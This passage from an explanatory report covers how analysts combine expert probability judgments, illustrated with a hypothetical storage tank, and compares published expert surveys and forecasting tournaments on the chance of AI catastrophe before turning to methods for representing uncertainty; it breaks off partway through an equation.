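Suppose that three engineers give the tank a 0.1%, 1% and 50% chance of a fatal explosion. Their arithmetic mean is 17% and their median is 1%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The engineers' odds are about 0.001, 0.01 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.022, which corresponds to a probability of 2.1%. A company that would redesign the tank if the risk exceeded 5% would do so if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used either of the other methods.

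The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the engineers is right and each is equally likely to be right. The highest estimate dominates it. If the most optimistic engineer changed her estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would still be 17%, but removing the most pessimistic engineer's estimate would lower it to 0.55%.

The median doesn't depend on how far the other estimates are from it. If the median is 1%, a pessimistic expert could say 2% or 99% without changing it. This protects the company's estimate from a crank, but it also discards a warning from the only engineer who has noticed a real fault.

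The geometric mean of odds treats a tenfold increase in the odds as the mirror image of a tenfold decrease. An extremely low estimate therefore matters as much as an extremely high one. If the optimist said one in a million, the result would fall to 0.2%, and if she said zero it would be zero whatever anyone else thought. (Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves leads to a contradiction. For two experts who say 1% and 99%, it gives about 10% for the event and about 10% for its opposite.)

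An argument for averaging odds is that the answer is the same whether the engineers learn something before or after the analyst combines their estimates. Suppose a test result is ten times more likely if the tank is going to explode than if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 18% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 34% if each engineer updates first and 67% if the analyst updates the mean. The analyst can remove this discrepancy by giving more weight to the pessimist after the engineers update, because the pessimist's estimate implied a higher probability of that test result. This is reasonable if the engineers hold rival theories and the result supports one of them.

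All three methods can fail when the engineers know different things. If each had independently found a different fault, the combined evidence might justify a higher probability than any of them gave, but an average cannot exceed the highest estimate.

In this example, the choice of method affects the result more than a tenfold increase in the optimist's estimate, which would raise the mean only from 17.0% to 17.3% and the odds-based figure from 2.1% to 4.5%. Weights can matter even more. With the weights of 57%, 43% and 0% from the earlier table, the weighted mean is 29% if expert A gave the 50% estimate and expert B the 1%, but about 0.5% if expert C gave the 50% and expert A the 0.1%. An analyst who reports only the final figure therefore leaves out most of what the owner needs to know.

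The same problem arises when experts give ranges. A simple method is to average the lower limits and, separately, the upper limits. Jiang and colleagues consider this a reasonable option within IDEA, though they call the evidence mixed. Cooke and colleagues consider it a severe mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the method gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both ranges as possibilities.

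The method of combining experts' answers also affected single best guesses. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 minced beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. Averaging the experts' middle values gave 533, while combining their distributions first and then taking the middle value gave a number close to 200.

### Known distortions

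Overconfidence is the best-documented problem. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke's studies failed a calibration test that a perfectly calibrated expert should fail only 5% of the time. Some may have failed because the questions were related, which Calleo's simulations show can make many well-calibrated experts fail. Related questions are less likely to explain why experts who answered the same questions scored so differently. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst's.

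People also stay too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Specialists can also anchor on their own answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that doctors who estimate the results of two treatments will base one figure on the other, so analysts should not treat the two as independent. Under IDEA, experts give their lowest and highest values before their best estimate, partly so that they don't settle on one figure and add a narrow margin around it.

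The wording of a question can change the answer even when the event is the same. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several branches, people should have moved all of those branches' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. An expert panel that works from an incomplete list of accidents is likely to underestimate the probability of the accidents missing from the list.

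Very small probabilities are especially sensitive to the form of the question. Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic clinicians how likely psychiatric patients were to harm somebody. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer sheet offered finer choices at the low end of the scale, and instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect. Hanea and Nane describe experts who give 0% as the lower limit for a small percentage, although the limit is supposed to leave a 5% chance of a lower value and a percentage cannot be below 0. Analysts sometimes add a tiny number such as 0.00000001 to such answers so that the software will run, but this number is not based on what the expert believes.

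Calibration is also hard to test for very low probabilities, for the same reason that a record without accidents is weak evidence of low risk. By the 3/n rule, a forecaster who repeatedly gives a probability of 0.1% would need about 3,000 independent forecasts with no events to show that the true rate was no higher.

### Forecasts further ahead

Some people are consistently good at forecasting near-term events. Colson and Cooke cite a five-year tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The winning team, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 volunteers based on their results. But the questions concerned current affairs, and most had answers within about a year.

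Experts' forecasts tend to be less accurate over longer periods. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research did little better than chance at forecasting five years ahead. How much accuracy declines depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues later checked forecasts of up to 25 years, made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both subjects involve slow change from a known starting point, which probably makes them easier to predict than the effects of a new technology.

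### When no answers arrive

Analysts can score test questions only in fields where the answers become known, so for an unprecedented event they have to use questions from a related field. Hanea and Nane give the example of a parasite that had recently appeared in a new species of oyster. No data existed on that combination, so the analysts tested the experts on the same parasite in another oyster and on a related parasite in the new one. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how well experts can apply their knowledge of one case to another in this way.

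The form of the question may matter as much as the subject. Cooke's model tests experts on quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples, but the owner of the tank wants the probability of a single event. Hanea and Nane recommend asking test and target questions in exactly the same format, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. In studies they cite, experts who were better at estimating separate quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities were related.

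Researchers who estimate AI risks face both problems. Touzet and colleagues call for structured elicitation with calibration, and an analyst could test AI specialists by asking them to forecast next year's cyber attacks or the results of an experiment now under way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants thought that useful estimates need people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are scarce. They discussed using general forecasters or language models instead, but it is unclear whether forecasters or models that do well on other questions would also do well on AI risks.

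Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of an estimate, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with experts' predictions. This can expose a bad estimate of that part, but it can't show whether the same experts are right about a catastrophe that has never happened. Their estimate is needed before any such catastrophe, so it can't usefully be checked by waiting for one.

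## What probabilities have experts given for AI catastrophe?

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from less than 0.1% to 80%. Much of this variation arises because the questions differ in the harm they describe, the deadline and the assumed safeguards. But AI specialists and trained forecasters have also disagreed by a factor of eight on the same question, and two small groups chosen for their opposing views disagreed by a factor of more than 100. All of these figures are degrees of belief, since there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

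### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its best-known question is how likely they think it is that progress in AI will, at any time in the future, cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts gave each person only some of the questions, and 1,321 people answered this one. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

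AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the same question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

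The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion, because the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, taking three versions of the question together. In 2023, the share had been between 41% and 51%, depending on the version, according to figures quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. (That article also calls the 5% median a mean, although the mean was three times as high.)

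The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and opinions may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, 34% had preferred slower progress, although the two surveys may have asked different questions of different people.

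### A tournament and a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 specialists in various catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions. They made forecasts alone, exchanged arguments in teams and then revised their forecasts.

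The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians were higher for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, at 12% for specialists and 2.1% for superforecasters.

The Institute now also surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces. In May and June 2026 it asked about the same 10% threshold under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

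| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Combining the two rows into one overall probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The Institute first tried to measure this by asking experts what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while being certain that they would be wrong. After readers objected, the Institute changed the report's wording to match the question.

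### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported much higher probabilities for a much broader kind of catastrophe. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk, using three rounds of the anonymous Delphi procedure described in the previous section. Experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields by dividing their probability among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030.

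An outcome counted as "catastrophic", the top level, if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, for example to democracy or privacy. In the business-as-usual scenario, where governments and companies continue their existing practices but take no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks.

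The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so it could be narrow even if the whole panel were badly wrong. The experts gave about 17% to misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and which is one of the risks closest to loss of control. Their estimate fell to 9% when they assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Under the same assumption, five other risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

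The financial criterion makes these figures much less alarming than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A disaster far short of human extinction could meet it, since Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005. An expert could also reach the threshold by adding up losses over five years, without expecting any single disaster. The Institute's panel expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI would cause only part of them.

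Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may not be equivalent. A million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad only if each death is valued at $100,000. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be severe enough to belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the study to a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm. If the panel's averages are right, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. It would be 85% if 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent. But Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high total, because they did not ask the panel for one and the catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, one AI-assisted cyber attack could count under several headings.

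### Putting the figures side by side

The main results have so little in common that it would make no sense to average them:

| Exercise | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at AI conferences | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at AI conferences | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
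| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | None | Medians 3%; 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists; superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | None | Medians 12%; 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Computer scientists, economists, technologists | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | Slow progress; rapid progress | Medians 2%; 10% |
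| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Same experts; superforecasters | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | Medians 62%; 70% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Experts on each risk | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | Late 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

Different definitions of catastrophe can account for much of the difference between estimates. The Institute's experts give a 1% chance or less that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2030. The experts in the Delphi study gave 21.5% for an event that causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

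The Institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is a closer match. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, which is similar in size to the Delphi figures. The Delphi panel still looks more pessimistic, because it gave 21.5% to a single type of risk and counted only events with far more deaths.

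### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of its extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, but 10% in a version that covered only cases where people could not control the AI. Any event that fits the second version also fits the first, so the second cannot be more probable. Respondents need not have contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Naming loss of control may have made it easier to imagine, just as mechanics overlooked faults that were missing from a fault tree.

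Questions about timing produce even larger inconsistencies. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for the automation of every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. Answers also depended on the format of the question. Researchers who gave a year for each probability put the 50% date for machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. These inconsistencies could affect researchers' risk estimates, which may depend on when they expect such machines.

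The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect among members of the public. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million among those who answered with odds and had examples of rare events for comparison. This suggests that "5%" from an untrained person may mean little more than "unlikely". It doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth, or that specialists would be as easy to influence.

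### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nine out of ten researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey did not respond, so its results could be far from the average view if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Of those who responded, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about 34% of those invited. If they were half as likely, they would make up about 68%.

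Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates. This eases concern about differences between those groups, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who did not reply. The bias could run in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks that employees of the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds its sample.

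People who take part because they are interested in AI risk can give very different answers from researchers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median audience member chose the range from 40% to 60%, while the median answer among researchers to almost the same question was 5%. The organisers had added a phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may explain part of the difference. They also attribute it partly to self-selection.

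A high estimate also doesn't mean extinction is a researcher's main concern. Portfolio mentions another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which they can already see.

Asking language models instead of people doesn't avoid these problems. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their 10% may reflect the human answers rather than provide a separate estimate, because the models learn from text that includes news about these surveys.

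### Experts against forecasters

The gap between specialists and superforecasters barely narrowed during the 2022 tournament, though participants had months to persuade each other. In 2023, the Institute tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

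Better information about the next few years would probably not have led the two groups to agree. They disagreed less about what AI would be able to do by 2030 than about what would follow. The worried participants thought people might well lose control of systems more capable than themselves, while the sceptics thought a prediction as extraordinary as extinction needed much stronger evidence. But when the Institute asked about a wider range of grave harms from AI over the next 1,000 years, the median was 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and whether it would be as bad as extinction.

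The 2026 panel provides more evidence that superforecasters are not simply optimistic about AI. Their median probability of an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, eight percentage points higher than the experts'.

On questions about AI progress that have resolved so far, the specialists were slightly more accurate than the superforecasters. In 2022, the specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of language models, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the Institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

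A superforecaster who underestimated how fast AI would improve has a reason to reconsider any risk estimate that depended on slow progress. But fast progress doesn't by itself show that people will lose control of AI, and someone who predicted the progress correctly could still be wrong about the loss of control. The Institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

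There are also reasons to doubt each group's estimates, which makes it hard to choose between them. Some specialists entered the field because they were already worried about AI, so their high estimates may partly reflect who becomes a specialist. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, which is weak evidence of their skill at forecasting unprecedented events 80 years away.

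### The dispute of September 2026

Estimates that AI researchers had discussed among themselves for years became a public controversy in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to build systems they could not control. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everybody by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

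The personal estimates that circulated afterwards were no easier to compare than the surveys. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two that seem far more pessimistic than Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no figure.

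These people were not a random sample of AI researchers either. Irving's estimate came from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risks. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the participants through its own contacts and acknowledged that members of safety teams were overrepresented.

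Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her as saying, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Waiting would be a poor test of Hubinger's estimate, because a decade without extinction is almost as likely if the risk is just over 10% as if it is 1%. Williams's estimate is easier to test in principle, but any regulation or coordinated slowdown would prevent the test. Khlaaf's objection applies less to the reasoning behind an estimate, because researchers can check parts of it, such as whether AI systems deceive their overseers.

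Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These remarks are consistent if his 10% means that he does not expect extinction but cannot rule it out. Axios notes that researchers often use the figure this way, while the public compares it with a 10% chance that a plane will crash. Hubinger, Hinton and the median AI Impacts respondent may therefore have given similar numbers because 10% is a convenient way to express serious doubt.

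The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025 by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, described how experts disagree about loss of control but gave no probability for it. Some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Their answers covered a similar range, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put the risk between 60% and 80%, while others thought it low and the evidence very weak. Another group said too little was known to make an estimate. A median leaves out people who give no estimate,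 so it can make a field look more willing to put a number on the risk than it is.

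## How can an estimate show how little is known?

An insurer who has counted thousands of claims and a researcher who can say only that a danger is serious may both put a risk at 10%. The number alone does not show that the researcher knows less. Analysts can show this by giving a distribution, a range or a rating of the evidence, or they can look for a decision that does not depend on the number. The more detailed methods require more knowledge, and none can estimate the risk from a scenario nobody has thought of.

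### Six levels of detail

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. For the new type of storage tank, they might look like this (with invented figures):

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | The tank could explode |
| 1 | The worst case | An explosion could kill all 2,000 people nearby |
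| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A reasonably foreseeable explosion would kill 50 |
| 3 | A best estimate | One explosion in 10,000 years, killing five |
| 4 | One risk curve | A probability for every number of deaths |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | Several such curves, with the analyst's confidence in each |

Level 0 is enough if a safeguard is cheap and obviously worthwhile, though Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, thinks few decisions about hazardous plants are that easy. At level 1, the analyst can always imagine something worse, so many engineers stop at level 2. Fire engineers, for example, design a public building for a severe but credible fire.

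Upper bounds are a poor way to compare risks. Suppose that one type of accident could plausibly kill 100 people but kills 2 on average, while another could kill 50 and kills 20 on average. A company that ranks them by their upper bounds will deal with the wrong one first. Best estimates avoid this problem, but they don't show how wrong they might be.

At level 4, the analyst combines chance and ignorance in a single curve. At level 5 she keeps them apart, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended. The distinction matters because two types of tank can have the same one-in-10,000 chance of exploding in any one year for different reasons. One type is familiar, and long records show that it explodes once in 10,000 years. The other type is new, and analysts are 90% confident that it practically never explodes but see a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it explode once in 1,000 years.

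Suppose a company runs 1,000 tanks of one type for 20 years and changes nothing. It should expect two explosions on average, whether the tanks are the familiar type or the new one. The chance of ten or more is about one in 20,000 with the familiar tanks and about one in ten with the new ones, because a flaw in the new type would affect every tank. An analyst who reports only the yearly probability hides this difference.

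A level 5 analysis can be complex and costly, and Paté-Cornell did not think that every decision needed it. It also depends on the list of hazards made at level 0, so an accident left off that list is missing from every curve in the family.

### Thousands of possible answers

To draw a curve at level 4, an analyst has to work out how uncertainty about each input affects the result. Suppose that the chance of a fatal explosion depends on three factors. For each one she considers three values, which she thinks are equally likely:

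| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad leaks per year | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a leak causes an explosion | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an explosion kills somebody outside the plant | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Multiplying the three best guesses gives one fatal explosion in a million years. But the 27 possible combinations of low, best and high values give results from one in a billion to one in 1,000 a year. If the factors are independent, the average of the 27 results is about one in 20,000 a year, which is 50 times the product of the best guesses. The average is higher because a tenfold error upwards adds much more to it than a tenfold error downwards takes away. The combination in which all three values are high accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average.

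If the company accepts no more than one fatal explosion in 100,000 years, the tank's risk is acceptable according to the best guesses but too high according to the average. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. The analyst could also have found it by multiplying the averages of the three factors, but people who give a "best guess" usually mean a middle or most likely value rather than an average.

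Real models have too many inputs for anyone to list every combination. In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of results above a given level is the estimated probability of exceeding that level.

The analyst can also find out which input contributes most to the uncertainty. Abrahamsson tried this on a simplified example of an ammonia store, for one kind of release in one kind of weather. The yearly frequency of the release contributed far more to the uncertainty in the risk than the wind speed or the size of the hole. To improve the estimate, it would therefore have made sense to get better failure data before getting a better gas model.

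The inputs may not be independent. If the analyst's three factors all depend on the same unknown property of the tank, they might all be high or all be low together, which would raise the average from one in 20,000 to about one in 3,000. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

An analyst can produce a family of curves by running one Monte Carlo simulation inside another. The outer loop draws values for things that are fixed but unknown, such as the error in a gas model, and the inner loop draws values for things that vary by chance, such as the weather. Abrahamsson drew 40 curves this way for the ammonia store, keeping uncertainty about the models separate from everything else. He allowed each of his two models to be wrong by up to 50% in either direction. But he noted that tests of such models had found errors of up to a factor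 of ten, so his curves were probably too close together.

The glossary in Arendt and colleagues' guide links "uncertainty" mainly to statistical variation in the input data, which Monte Carlo analysis handles well. The method can also cover doubt about a model if the analyst has an alternative model or a margin of error to put in. But if she left an accident out of the model, it will never appear in the results, even if a computer repeats the calculation a million times.

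### Ranges without probabilities

An analyst who cannot justify a distribution can give only the lowest and highest values of each input. In the example, this produces a range from one in a billion to one in 1,000 a year, with no claim about which values are more likely. If the top of the range were below the company's limit, the company could end the analysis there. Abrahamsson therefore considers intervals well suited to screening.

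The ranges widen quickly as more inputs are added. Abrahamsson calculated the concentration of ammonia 300 metres downwind of a ten-minute release and, for one class of weather, got an interval of 1,878 to 45,273 milligrams per cubic metre. A Monte Carlo analysis of the same case gave only a 5% chance of exceeding 12,110. The top of the interval is almost four times higher because it combines the largest hole, the slowest wind and the fastest outflow.

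But the lower figure depends on distributions that Abrahamsson chose for illustration, without a formal method. He assumed that wind speeds followed a bell curve around five metres per second, so winds of 1.5 metres per second or less would occur only about 1% of the time. The official Dutch method requires analysts to consider winds of about that speed in the same weather class, and it gave 19,990 milligrams. The Monte Carlo result looks more informative than the interval partly because it includes an assumption about the wind that may be wrong.

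A probability box, or p-box, gives more information than an interval but less than a full distribution. For each possible value of a quantity, it gives the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is no greater than that value. On a graph, these bounds form two curves, and the unknown true distribution lies somewhere between them. An analyst might use a p-box when, for example, they know that the average wind speed is between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second but don't know its exact value.

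The bounds can be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose that experts are at least 90% sure of each of three statements about the tank:

- A bad leak happens no more than once in 500 years.
- No more than 5% of leaks cause an explosion.
- No more than 10% of explosions kill somebody outside the plant.

If all three statements are true, the tank has at most one fatal explosion in 100,000 years, which is the company's limit. The tank can exceed the limit only if at least one statement is false. Each has at most a 10% chance of being false, so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 30%. It could also be zero, because the experts have not said how far below their bounds the true values might be. If the company wants to be 90% sure of meeting the limit, it cannot tell from this range whether to build the tank. Assuming that the statements are independent would lower the upper bound only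 to 27%, so the company needs more data or more detailed judgments.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) used this method in *Risks for animal and human health* to assess industrial pollutants in food. Three experts on exposure and three on toxicology gave probability bounds. The assessors repeated the calculation for every pairing of an exposure expert with a toxicology expert, so they did not have to average away the disagreements. They accepted that the bounds were much wider than a more refined analysis would give, which is not a drawback if the bounds are still narrow enough to make the decision.

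Some theorists apply the same idea to belief itself. They think a person with little evidence about the chance of an explosion can hold an imprecise probability, such as 0.1% to 10%, and should not have to name a single figure such as 2%. The range is more honest than an invented 2%, but she still needs a rule for deciding whether to build the tank when one end of the range favours building it and the other does not.

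An analyst who gives a range also has to know where it ends. Abrahamsson points out the paradox of claiming not to know a value while knowing its exact bounds. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) reserve the word "ignorance" for cases in which analysts cannot give a distribution or a meaningful range, perhaps because they do not know what outcomes are possible. P-boxes do not help in those cases either. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* lists probability bounds as a way of combining uncertainties, but not of identifying them.

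### Known and unknown odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each containing 100 balls. One has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $100 if the colours match. Most people prefer the urn with known odds, whichever colour they are betting on.

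No single set of probabilities can justify preferring the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. Someone who prefers it when betting on red seems to think the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of giving red. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she seems to think the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

One explanation is that people consider all the possible mixtures and give extra weight to the bad ones. Others may suspect that somebody has rigged the urn. The preference can persist even when the unknown urn looks better. In one variant, people know only that at least ten of the 100 balls in the second urn are winners. If every possible number of winners is equally likely, the chance of winning is 55%, yet most people still choose the urn with a 50% chance.

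Paté-Cornell adopts an account of rationality in which a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good or bad its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. By that standard, paying extra for the known urn is a mistake, because you could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on and have exactly a 50% chance of winning with the unknown urn, whatever is in it.

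This argument is less convincing for disasters, because people living near a tank cannot toss a coin to decide whether they win or lose from an explosion. They might reasonably judge each option by its worst plausible probability, but this rule can lead to poor choices. Suppose a company can afford to remove only one of two risks, each of which would kill ten people. One has a 2% chance of happening, and the other somewhere between 0% and 3%. A company that looks only at the worst plausible probability will remove the second, although its midpoint is only 1.5%. This is sensible only if there is some reason to distrust the midpoint.

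Someone with no special dislike of unknown odds can also have good reason to prefer known ones. For example, if the company with 1,000 tanks could survive two explosions but not 20, it should prefer the familiar tanks, even though both types have the same expected number of explosions. This reason doesn't apply to a single tank in a single year.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these methods start from a model, and the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when a calculated risk is extremely low. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then:

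P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

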